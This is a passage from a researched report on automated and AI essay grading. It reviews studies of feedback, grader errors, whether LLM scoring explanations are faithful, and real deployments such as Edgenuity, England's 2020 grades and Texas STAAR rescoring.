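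The half of Australian students who reported asking for feedback can't be compared with the half in Jansen and colleagues' study, where pupils received feedback as part of a lesson and about half did nothing with it. The Australian students may or may not have used the feedback they got. The survey also measured attitudes to feedback that students could ignore, unlike a grade. Buckingham Shum and Girdler add that few of the students could have tried an AI that worked from their own course materials, so opinions may have changed since.

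### Learning from AI and human feedback

Researchers who measure learning instead of opinions have found little reliable difference between AI and human feedback. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies with 4,813 students. In the 12 studies that compared scores after feedback, students with AI feedback did slightly better on average than those with human feedback (g = 0.25, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). The uncertainty range was −0.11 to 0.60, so the average effect could be anywhere from a slight disadvantage to a moderate advantage.

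This does not show that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. The studies differed so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.87, a large advantage for humans, to 1.37, a very large advantage for AI. An average of such different results is little help in predicting the effect in any particular course.

The word "AI" also covered a lot of older software. Only five of the 41 studies used generative models, while 20 used rule-based tools such as Grammarly, many of which correct grammar sentence by sentence. Language and writing accounted for 33 of the studies. An LLM's paragraph explaining why a student scored 1 out of 4 for evidence is quite different from a list of spelling mistakes.

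In later studies, students rated AI feedback more favourably relative to human feedback, by about 0.09 per year. The difference in learning between AI and human feedback showed no such trend. Students may have become more used to AI, or the feedback may have become more pleasant to read, without much effect on how well they did. But both comparisons rely on few studies, which largely leave out the most recent models.

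Unpublished studies could also distort the average. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which examined 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, found that correcting for publication bias cut the average benefit to about a third of its apparent size. Kaliisa and colleagues ran their own corrections and got estimates between 0.09 and 0.19.

Two direct comparisons of teacher and AI feedback favoured the teacher. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), students liked both kinds, but the instructor's feedback led to larger gains on a programming task. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) compared the two on student essays and found that students revised less with AI feedback, even though it offered more. It concluded that good feedback is not enough if students don't engage with it. Students may be more likely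 to start acting on a teacher's feedback because they expect to see the teacher again and may have to explain why they ignored the advice.

### What a reason adds to a bare grade

Telling students how a grader works in general seems to have little effect on their work. Orgill and colleagues' disclosure made no difference to test scores. Explaining a student's own score is more likely to affect their work, because it gives them something to act on. To measure the effect of the explanation, researchers need to compare students who see only a grade with students who see the same grade with comments.

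Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, report an experiment with 464 students on introductory psychology courses at two American universities. The students wrote a 500-word essay as part of a course exam and revised it a week later. Everyone could consult the rubric. The researchers randomly varied whether students saw comments, whether they saw their grade, and whether they received a sentence of praise. They told some of those who saw comments that the instructor had written them, and others that a computer had.

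In fact, all the comments came from the same mixture of sources. ETS's e-rater commented on grammar and style, while the instructor and a researcher commented on content. A typical comment was that the student should discuss all the components of a theory and that some were missing. This was close to a reason for the score, since it identified what the essay lacked under the rubric, but it did not include how many marks the student lost for the omission.

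The table gives average scores out of 100 for the revised essay, adjusted for differences in the first draft. The first drafts averaged 74.4.

| What students saw | Grade hidden | Grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Comments under a computer's name | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Comments under the instructor's name | 82.7 | 79.6 |

Seeing a grade alone barely helped students. Those who also saw comments scored 4 to 5 points higher, which is nearly a full standard deviation of the adjusted scores. Overall, it made no significant difference to improvement whose name was on the comments, even though students rated those attributed to the instructor as more accurate and more helpful. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same pattern in trainee teachers' ratings and revisions.

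Adding a grade to the comments lowered the average score by about 3 points when the comments were attributed to the instructor, but made little difference when they were attributed to the computer. Students who saw their grade also reported more negative emotions and less confidence in their own ability. This fits the interaction model, in which discouragement can stop students from acting on comments they have already accepted as right.

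Students with low first scores reacted most strongly to who had supposedly graded them. Among those who saw comments, also showing the grade lowered the revised score from 77.2 to 72.1 when the grader was said to be the instructor, but raised it from 72.1 to 75.5 when it was said to be the computer. Perhaps a bad mark from a computer feels less like a personal judgement. The Australian students' comments about personal risk are consistent with this. *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* also suggests that learners revised more under an AI label because they worried less about being judged. But each of these low-scoring groups had only about 20 students, and medium and high scorers did worse when shown a grade, regardless of who had supposedly given it.

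Earlier research found grades more harmful. Lipnevich and Smith describe a 1988 experiment by Ruth Butler in which students who received individual comments improved by almost 30% on a task, while those who received grades, with or without comments, did worse than before. In the psychology experiment, by contrast, students who received both still did much better than those without comments. Butler argued that grades draw attention to how students compare with each other. The effect may depend on how strongly a grade leads students to make that comparison.

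A practical response is to delay the grade. Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner, in *Effects of Temporary Mark Withholding on Academic Performance*, start from the idea that students neglect feedback partly because they can see the mark so easily, so teachers should release the comments first. An automated grader could easily do this, or leave the score off a practice draft altogether. Students might not object much, since focus group participants in Lipnevich and Smith's (2009) *I really need feedback to learn* named detailed comments as the most useful kind of feedback.

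The 2008 experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about LLM graders. E-rater supplied part of the feedback and 30% of the final score, so students who fixed the errors it flagged were partly scored by the same program. People wrote the comments on content, and an LLM's comments might be less accurate. The students revised the same essay, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the students' next essays would be better.

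### Better proofs from students who were not satisfied

In *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2024) tested explanations that come directly from the grading. An induction proof shows that a statement holds for a first number, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. Their grader marked each proof right or wrong on seven rubric points and added up the results. For each failed point, the student saw a prewritten sentence, for instance that the proof seemed to lack a correct inductive hypothesis (the assumption that the statement holds for the numbers so far). Because the same check produced both the score and the explanation, the two always matched, although both could be wrong.

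The researchers randomly assigned students in a discrete mathematics course at the University of Illinois to three groups, and 169 of them made a real attempt at the three proofs. The 68 in the control group saw the seven rubric points after submitting a proof and judged their own work. The others got the grader's feedback on one failed point at a time, either the earliest in the proof (59 students) or a random one (42 students).

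All the groups started at about the same level. On the hardest proof, students' best attempts averaged 51% in the control group, against 69% and 76% in the groups with feedback. Feedback raised scores by about 11 percentage points across all three proofs, after adjusting for students' first attempts. It made no significant difference which failed point students heard about.

Yet Orgill and colleagues report that only about half of the students were satisfied with the grader and felt it had helped them improve. Some reasonably wanted more detailed feedback, since the grader's sentences described what was wrong but not how to fix it. A university that relied on the satisfaction survey might have dropped the grader even though it was working.

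The 11 points are probably an overestimate of what students learned. Students with the grader could keep submitting until it accepted their proof, while the control group had to decide for themselves when to stop. The researchers also measured each student's best attempt at a proof they had already been working on, and did not test students later without the grader. Because the control group never saw a bare score, the experiment can't separate the benefit of being given a reason from the benefit of knowing that something was still wrong.

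Few other experiments address the question this directly. The small short-answer trial that compared individual feedback with a general explanation found no significant gain on a second attempt. Lipnevich and Smith had the right comparison groups but asked students about accuracy and helpfulness, not whether they trusted the grader or considered it fair. Zhao and colleagues gave students reasons tied to the score but had no group that received the score alone. None of these researchers counted requests for a regrade, so their results don't show whether reasons make students more likely to accept a low grade or better able to challenge it. There is fairly good evidence that giving a reason can improve a revision, but almost none that it does so by increasing trust.

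### Mistakes in the student's favour

Acting on feedback only helps if the feedback is right, and students are better at noticing some mistakes than others. Orgill and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into an automated grader. When it marked wrong answers as correct, students learned less, because they were less likely to suspect a mistake. When it marked right answers as wrong, some students learned less, but others were hardly affected, probably because they were more engaged with the material.

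In a sample question from Orgill and colleagues' paper, students must say what a short piece of code does. The code copies numbers from a list into a new one and stops at the first positive number. Suppose a student answers that it copies all the numbers that aren't positive. Given the list −1, 2, −3, the student would expect −1 and −3, but the code stops at the 2 and returns only −1. If the grader rejects the answer, the student has a reason to reread the code and may find the misunderstanding, but if the grader accepts it, the student will probably move on and make the same mistake in the exam.

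Zhao and colleagues found such errors in a sample of graded proofs. The software had sometimes accepted a proof that began with the number 1 when it should have begun with 0, which leaves a case unproved. It had also rejected some correct starting points. Students would probably recheck a rejected proof but would have little reason to recheck an accepted one.

This also limits how far a university can rely on complaints and satisfaction surveys to judge its grader. Students seldom complain about marks that are too high, and may take them as evidence that the grader is accurate. A grader that tends to mark too high could therefore seem more trustworthy than one that errs equally often in both directions, while doing more harm to learning.

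The usual warnings cover only one kind of error. Orgill and colleagues' disclosure, for example, advised students on answers marked incorrect but not on answers marked correct. Explaining the score might help if the grader also explained full marks. A student could notice a mistake if the explanation credited them with saying that the code stops at the first positive number when they had never said so. But this works only if students read the explanations for marks they are happy with, and they may well skim them.

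## Whether the stated reasons are the real reasons, and whether the grades are right

Students who read an LLM's reason for a score will usually assume that it describes how the LLM arrived at the score, but it may not. If the LLM gives the score first, the reason only has to fit that score. If the reason comes first, it can influence the score, but so can other features of the essay that the reason may not mention, such as its length. Even experts find it difficult to explain particular outputs of these models, which Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* calls "black boxes".

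Some developers design models to produce the score and the reasons separately. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RABIT*, had a large model write reasons for the grades of spoken English answers, then trained a small model on them. The small model has separate output parts for the score and the reasons. Training the parts together should make the score and reasons more likely to agree, but the part that writes the reasons doesn't calculate the score.

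Suppose the grader gave the bus essay 1 out of 4 for evidence mainly because the essay was short. The student follows the stated reason and replaces the remark about their friends with passenger figures. The essay is now better but the mark stays the same, and the student may decide that evidence doesn't matter. If the grade was final, the student might use an appeal to disprove a reason that had little to do with the grade.

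### Testing a scoring reason

Researchers can test faithfulness with a revision test, in which they change only the feature that the reason names and grade the essay again. For the bus essay, they would replace the remark with passenger figures in the same number of words, since a longer replacement would change the length too. If the reason is faithful, the evidence mark should rise. They should also try an edit that the reason doesn't mention, such as using a few more advanced words. If that raises the mark just as much, the reason hasn't identified a feature that affects the mark more than others do.

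A padding test adds sentences that repeat earlier points and contain no new evidence. The mark should stay the same or fall. If it rises, the grader rewards length, whatever reasons it gives. The revision test checks whether a stated reason affects the mark, while the padding test looks for an unstated influence, so a grader can pass one and fail the other.

Both tests require repeated grading because an LLM can give the same essay different marks. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had two ChatGPT models grade 15 essays five times each with identical instructions. Marks for a single criterion typically had a standard deviation of roughly two to five points out of 100. A three-point rise after one revision could therefore be due to chance.

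### Dividing a score between length and evidence

Feature attribution quantifies these influences. The usual method, which SHAP uses, is the Shapley value, originally a way in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. An invented scorer that responds to only two features shows how it works.

| Essay | Score |
|---|---|
| Short, no evidence (the base score) | 3 |
| Long, no evidence | 5 |
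| Short, with evidence | 3.5 |
| Long, with evidence | 6 |

A student writes a long essay with evidence and gets 6, which is 3 points above the base. The credit for each feature depends on which one we add first. If we start with length, it adds 2 points (from 3 to 5) and evidence then adds 1 (from 5 to 6). If we start with evidence, it adds 0.5 and length then adds 2.5. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

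Length: (2 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.25

Evidence: (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

The two values add up to 3, the whole difference from the base. For a scorer with n features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum covers every such set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is how much the score changes when feature i is added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, every share is one half.

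A written reason that praised only the student's evidence would be misleading, because evidence accounts for a quarter of the 3 points. A revision test alone might not reveal this, because removing the evidence does lower the score, from 6 to 5. The padding test would reveal it, because stretching a short essay with no evidence raises the score from 3 to 5. Students given a faithful explanation of this scorer would learn that they should write more, which is bad advice, but the explanation would at least alert the teacher that the scorer is bad.

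Real graders are harder to analyse. A scorer with 61 features has more than two quintillion possible combinations of them, so software uses shortcuts. It also can't remove a feature such as sentence length from an essay, so it typically fills in values from other essays, which can produce combinations of values that no student's essay would have.

### Explaining a neural network through a copy

Since a neural network doesn't work from measurements, researchers can train a second model to predict the network's scores from measurements of the same essays, and calculate Shapley values for the second model. These values describe the network only as far as the second model matches it, so Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, checked the match before interpreting anything, an approach they call "fidelity-first". One of them works for the education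 company Pearson, though they built these graders only for research.

Hemenway and Wolfe used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing tasks by American pupils in grades 6 and 8. For each task they trained one network to score expression and another to score conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. The six networks' scores agreed well with those of human markers (QWK of 0.78 to 0.89). They then measured 61 properties of each response and compared four ways of reproducing the networks' scores from these measurements.

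The best copy was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in a network's scores on responses it had not seen. A simpler copy grouped the measurements under familiar headings such as vocabulary and cohesion. A teacher would find it much easier to read, but it reproduced only 33% to 57% of the variation, even though Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on the same responses they had used to build it.

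In all six random forests, the most important measurement was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", which was also consistently important, simply rises with each sentence up to the fifth. Both depend partly on how much the pupil wrote.

The copies for expression and conventions also shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important measurements. Hemenway and Wolfe found that measurements matching the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions. A pupil who got a low conventions mark and read that grammar was the problem might therefore have lost marks for something else.

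But the networks may also have responded to grammar in ways the copies could not capture, since the 61 measurements included only crude checks for grammar and punctuation errors. One researcher decided which measurements matched which part of the rubric, and nobody checked this independently. The figure for expression may be too high, because cohesion strength counted as a match despite depending partly on length. A copy that is accurate on average can still be wrong about one pupil's essay, so the method seems more useful for developers checking a grader than for pupils asking about a grade. Developers should be careful about showing pupils the results, since just describing such a technique raised learners' stated trust in an earlier experiment.

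Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026), in *Through the Sentence Lens*, tried to build the explanation into the grader by scoring individual sentences. Few essay collections have marks for each sentence, so the researchers derived approximate ones from whole-essay marks and trained models on them. For language quality, most of these models did about as well as a model that scored the whole essay. For content, the approach worked better on tasks with shorter texts, perhaps because a longer argument depends on how the sentences fit together. Sentence scores could show a student which sentence was clumsy, but the bus essay's main fault is a missing sentence, which would have no score.

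### Whether an LLM judges each criterion separately

LLM graders often give a mark and a comment for each rubric criterion, which suggests that they judge the criteria separately. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) tests whether they do by looking inside 25 openly available models. The models graded answers from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan that uses six criteria in all and up to four per task.

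The researchers took 26 strong answers and had another LLM damage each one on a single criterion, for example by adding grammar errors. Two trained BESTEP raters correctly identified the damaged criterion every time. For each criterion, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on the original and damaged answers. The average difference was a "direction" inside the model that corresponded to better grammar, better vocabulary and so on.

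Next, they added one of these directions to the model's activity while it graded a damaged answer. If the model judged grammar separately, pushing it towards "better grammar" should raise the score of an answer with damaged grammar more than pushing it towards "better vocabulary" would.

The choice of direction made almost no difference. Five of the six matching directions raised the score, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on scales that go up to 5 or 6. But the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.007 points, less than 2% of the effect. In ten comparisons between the criteria that could be measured most reliably, the matching direction never had a detectable advantage. The spelling and punctuation direction generally raised scores the most. The models represented some criteria differently in the two longer tasks, but this hardly affected which direction raised the score.

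If larger graders work the same way, a comment that a student lost marks for vocabulary may just reflect an overall impression. The models in this experiment were far smaller than commercial ones, and their developers had not trained them to follow instructions. Their scores also had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores. The seven best models gave the same result, though, so poor grading probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the measured directions were also imprecise, and the matching advantage rose to about 8% among the most reliable quarter of directions.

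Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test gets around this problem. The test divides writing ability into parts, and a language model's rating can affect the total only through the part it belongs to. A low vocabulary rating, for example, lowers the total by a known amount. The rating may still be wrong or be based on the wrong thing, but its effect on the total is certain. AnalyticScore and the proof grader at Illinois get a similar guarantee by calculating the score from separate checks.

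### Human markers' reasons

Human markers may not be much better at explaining their marks. Huang and colleagues point to the halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression affects the marks for each criterion. An LLM could have learned the same habit from people.

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 sets of marks that ten expert tutors gave to 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors marked each story out of 40 across ten criteria, such as plot and characters, and highlighted passages as evidence. The researchers reconstructed a score from each tutor's explanation, then deleted parts of the explanation and recalculated the score. Deleting one of the most important criteria, such as description, lowered the score by about 25% on average, while deleting highlighted passages barely changed it. The researchers suggest that tutors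 may choose the passages mostly to justify a judgement they have already made.

Part of this result follows from the formula, which gives each highlighted passage the value of the mark for its criterion and then averages the passages. If a tutor gives plot 3 out of 4 and highlights four passages, each passage is worth 0.75, and the average is 0.75. Deleting three of the passages doesn't change the average, however much they influenced the tutor. The tutors' actual marks also stayed fixed, so the audit can't show what caused them.

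Talsania and colleagues also tried to predict the total marks from the number of passages highlighted for each criterion, but these counts explained only 16% of the variation in marks. A highlighted passage can be a strength or a fault, though, so the counts wouldn't predict marks well even if tutors based every mark on the highlighted passages. It's still reasonable to suspect that people justify their marks afterwards, because older psychological research cited in the paper found that people often can't report accurately what drove their judgements.

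This makes human reasons an uncertain standard for machine ones. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) compares the reasons LLMs and human raters give using cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are. A close match would mean the LLM gives the kind of reason a person would, but both could still leave out what actually determined the score. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, evaluate both LLM reasons and SHAP values, though for ratings of teaching quality. A revision test is more informative because it doesn't depend on how convincing the reason sounds.

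### How accurate the grades are

A grade can be wrong even when the stated reason for it is the real one. OpRaise, the Cambridge-led project that ran the focus groups on AI marking, also tested the accuracy of AI marks. Its researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025. They tried 27 prompts per model, used the best one for each, and averaged the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

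| University | Essays | Same degree class as human mark | Average gap (out of 100) | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The main British degree classes are only ten marks wide, so a gap of five marks will often change the class. QWK at Cambridge was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, but lower at the other two universities. These results include the essays the researchers used to choose the prompts, so the figures may make the AI's grading look slightly more accurate than it is.

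When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did 84% of the time. The models also agreed with each other more than with the human markers, because they had similar biases.

All the models gave too many middling marks. On average, every model gave several points less to essays that a human had marked at 75, and several points more to essays that a human had marked at 50. The spread of AI marks was 47% to 82% of the spread of human marks, depending on the model and university. Telling the models about this tendency did not remove it. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the project's leader, Deborah Talmi, warns that relying on such models "underestimates brilliance".

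We would expect some squeezing even from a perfect grader, because human marks contain random error and the highest ones include some lucky essays that deserve less. If a single marker's reliability were 68%, as in the earlier example, the true scores would have about 82% of the spread of the marks. That could explain the best of OpRaise's results but not the others, especially as the universities had already moderated the human marks.

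The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. These correlations were small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. This difference is the basis for the complaint that AI rewards style over substance. The findings don't come from a padding test, so they don't prove that adding words would raise a mark.

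It also conflicts with *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, in which Mathew, Taher and colleagues found that GPT and Llama models tend to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people do. One possible explanation is that human marks depend more on length when essays range from a few lines to several pages than when everyone writes to a word limit. Either way, a university can't assume its own grader has a particular length bias without testing it.

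In August 2026, Kay and colleagues reported that AI usually marked essays higher than humans did. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university using a rubric of seven criteria, and tried four ways of instructing each model. The human marks averaged 66.1. Seven of the eight AI averages were higher, by up to 7.3 points, though one of the seven differences was not statistically significant.

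This seems to differ from OpRaise's result, but in both studies the AI gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did and strong essays lower ones. In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, essays with a human mark of 50 got about 16 more points from the AI and those with a human mark of 80 got about 13 fewer, which puts them at about 66 and 67. This narrowing can raise or lower a class's average, depending on whether most of its essays are below or above the mark at which the AI and human markers agree. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark per essay, so random error in those marks probably exaggerates the narrowing.

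They also found that the way they presented the essays changed the marks considerably. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 62.5 when it had only the rubric and the essay, but 73.4 when it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. That is the difference between an upper second and a first, and a reason that discussed only the essay would not mention this effect. Errors were also larger in the marks for individual criteria than in the totals. For example, one version of ChatGPT-4o gave 16 points too many for content on average, and some marks for organisation were about 40 points away from the human's. A total can therefore look reasonable even when the marks that supposedly explain it are far off.

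Models released since these studies may do better, and there is already some more favourable evidence on particular criteria. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) compared three LLMs with individual human raters on writing by learners of English. Its reference scores combined the judgements of up to 80 trained raters, a much better standard than one marker. The LLMs tended to beat single raters at finding a learner's relative weaknesses on several criteria, while people were better at finding relative strengths. An AI's comment about what to improve may therefore be more reliable than the mark next to it.

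Another favourable account comes from No More Marking, a company that sells AI marking to schools. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon, two of its leaders, describe its AI judges, which use comparative judgement. A judge sees two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and software turns many such choices into a ranking. On children's creative writing, two people pick the same piece about 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

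These figures can't easily be compared with OpRaise's. Picking the better of two pieces is easy when they are far apart in quality, and a grader that gives marks in too narrow a range can still put the pieces in the right order. The company hasn't published its evidence in a form that would let outsiders check how far apart the pieces in each pair were. Christodoulou has tried and failed to think of a way to trick the judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but the company's plans for deliberate attacks, like those used to test facial recognition, were still only ideas. Humans make 10% of the judgements. This kind of ranking gives students no reasons, so the company would have to produce any explanation separately and test whether it reflects the real reasons for the ranking.

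### What a trustworthy scoring reason would contain

The evidence supports a few requirements. The reason should give the marks for each criterion, and a fixed formula should turn them into the total, because LLMs may not keep the criteria separate on their own. It should quote the passage at issue so that the student can check the description. But a quotation doesn't prove that the passage affected the mark, so the developer also needs to run revision and padding tests. For the bus essay, the result might read like this invented example:

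*Evidence: 1 out of 4. Your only support is "Everyone I know would take the bus if it were free", which is a personal impression. When we replaced it with passenger figures of the same length, the grader gave 3 out of 4 in nine of ten attempts. When we added 100 words without new evidence, the mark stayed at 1.*

Testing every essay this way would take more work than writing a comment, though a program can grade twenty versions of an essay far more easily than a lecturer can. A developer could instead test a sample of essays and publish the results. These would show how often the grader's reasons are faithful, but not whether a particular reason is.

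The reason should also include how uncertain the mark is, given as a range. That range should come from comparisons with human marks on similar work at the same university. Repeated grading would give too narrow a range, because OpRaise's models repeated their own errors almost perfectly. The range should be wider for very high and very low marks if the grader makes its largest errors there. A student with a 68 could then see that the grader can't reliably tell an upper second from a first, and would have good grounds to ask a person to read the essay.

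## Courses and public exams that have used automated grading

In the best-documented cases of real use, most students saw a mark and perhaps a sample answer, which is much less information than a scoring reason with test results. They had to work out for themselves how the software had judged them. These students were not randomly assigned to different graders or explanations, so the cases can't show what caused their reactions. The cases can show how people behave when the mark counts, which few of the experiments could. The sample is also skewed, because reporters have little reason to write about a grader that nobody complains about.

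### What students infer from a bare verdict

Hsu, Li and colleagues, in *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021), studied a programming course for non-specialists at the University of Illinois. About 600 students had to explain short pieces of code in plain English, and an automated grader marked each answer right or wrong. The marks counted towards the course grade. The instructor told the class that the grader used "NLP" (natural language processing), that it was pretty good but not bulletproof, and that students should report mistakes. After each answer, students saw their mark and some sample correct answers, but no explanation of the mark.

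The researchers surveyed 49 students and interviewed 22 others. More than three quarters thought the grader looked for keywords, which was partly right. The grader was a simple statistical model that weighted each word and each pair of neighbouring words, based on past answers that people had marked. Most students did not realise that some of the weights were negative, so an unnecessary word could lose them the mark.

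One interviewee wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible, and found that this worked only sometimes. Longer answers tended to score lower. This is the only case in the study where a mistaken belief about the grader clearly led to a bad strategy, although the paper is often cited as if the problem were general. Half of the interviewees thought the grader preferred technical terms from class to everyday words, which probably did them no harm. Four tried to memorise sample answers or keywords, which could have earned them marks without improving their code-reading.

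Students were much further out about how often the grader made mistakes.

| What students estimated | Average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the grader marked wrong | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that the grader marked correct | 17% | 15% |
| Answers marked wrong that really were wrong | 55% | 94% |
| Answers marked correct that really were correct | 85% | 76% |

Students whose answers failed typically thought there was almost a 50% chance that the grader was wrong, when the real chance was 6%. Students whose answers passed were slightly too confident in the verdict. Their trust was poorly calibrated in both cases, each time in their own favor. Hsu and colleagues suggest that students remember mistakes against them more, that the course forum was full of complaints about such mistakes, and that students can't easily tell a wrong verdict from a right one. Azad,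 Chen and colleagues, in *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, describe using a similar grader at the same university on a midterm worth 10% of the final grade. According to Hsu and colleagues, the way students appealed in Azad's research also suggested that they couldn't reliably spot the grader's errors.

Students who thought that correct answers were often marked wrong were also more likely to consider the grading unfair and to be dissatisfied with it in exams. The supposed errors may have upset them, or students who were already unhappy may have imagined more errors. Their estimates of how often this happened weren't linked to satisfaction with the grading of homework, where they had unlimited attempts.

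In exams, staff re-marked every answer that the grader had rejected, whether or not the student appealed, and never took back a mark that the grader had given by mistake. But the course hadn't announced this policy, and some interviewees suggested that staff should start double-checking exam answers. A one-sentence announcement from the instructor might have removed much of the worry. The disclosure that Orgill and colleagues later wrote didn't mention human checking of exam marks either.

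### When the keyword theory is right

In September 2020, Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. The Independent quotes his mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, who found him in tears. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, which draws on a report in The Verge, she told him that some teachers mark more harshly than others, and he replied that his mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his work. As far as the reports show, nobody had told him that software was grading him, and he inferred it from the speed.

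Edgenuity showed the correct answers at the end of each assignment. Dana Simmons studied them for a few days and concluded that the software was scanning for particular words. Her son began writing two long sentences followed by a list of relevant keywords, and got full marks. Other students told The Verge that they did something similar. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some found they could get a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box.

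According to the company's help page, some answers got 0% if they contained no keywords and 100% if they contained at least one. This was an honest explanation of the procedure, and students could use it to get marks without answering the question. Once Lazare Simmons understood the grader, his marks went up, but he had good reason to trust it less.

Teachers could override the software's marks but apparently seldom did. Short answers were only a small part of the work on the platform, which more than 20,000 American schools were using. Dana Simmons pointed out that her son was getting top marks because his parents had graduate degrees and were interested in technology. Students without such parents presumably kept getting the marks the keyword rule gave them.

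### England's calculated grades in 2020

The algorithm that produced A-level grades in England in 2020 never read any student work, so it was not an automated grader. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Schools gave the exam boards a proposed grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's model then calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, with an adjustment for how well the new group had done in earlier exams. It assigned those grades in order of the ranking. If the model gave a school two A grades in maths, the student ranked third got a B, however good that student's work had been.

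Ofqual consulted on the principles in the spring and published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than those the teachers had proposed. Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Students received their teachers' grades unless the calculated grade was higher.

The model was meant to correct for schools that graded generously, much as the software in Kizilcec's experiment corrected for classmates who did. A short description of the correction seemed to reassure Kizilcec's disappointed learners. In England, however, students who understood the method learned that their grades depended partly on how strangers at the same school had done in earlier years. Explaining a procedure can only help if people consider it fair when they hear about it.

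It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the method and how much was about the grades. Teachers gave about 38% of entries an A or A*, compared with about 28% under the model. There was little evidence that the teachers' grades were more accurate, but they disappointed far fewer people. We don't know whether students would have objected to the same formula if it had raised their grades.

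### Rescoring in Texas

Texas uses an automated grader on a much larger scale. Its state tests, known as STAAR, assess pupils every year from third grade through high school, and since December 2023 software has scored most of the written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that developers trained the software on 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The software sends an answer to a human scorer if its confidence in the score is low, or if the answer contains something it doesn't recognise, such as slang or a lot of Spanish. People score about a quarter of the answers. The Texas Education Agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year, and to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of about 6,000.

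The agency announced the change in the autumn of 2023, at a conference and in training for test coordinators. It released the details in December, when it first used the software. Some educators said the change surprised them. Lori Rapp, superintendent of the Lewisville district, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros on written answers that month. She said that districts hadn't seen enough of how the system worked, and that hers couldn't tell whether the software or the test question had caused the increase.

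Officials responded that the software was not a chatbot and did not learn from one answer to the next. In *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of its own scoring, the Texas Education Agency concluded that the results were accurate, reliable and fair. The agency also gave other explanations for the zeros. Most pupils who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score, and a 2023 redesign allowed zeros for incoherent or unsupported answers, where previously only blank answers got them. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a fact sheet from a regional body that supports schools, educators could look at the answers themselves, and pupils had written off topic or not answered the question.

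Districts continued to doubt the scores. A school or parent can ask for a person to rescore a test for $50, with no charge if the score goes up. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported rapid growth in these requests. The table combines its figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), with figures for raised scores in 2025 from Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

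| Spring | Requests to rescore reading tests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not given | not given |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

The first figure may be incomplete or may count something different, since Dallas alone asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024.

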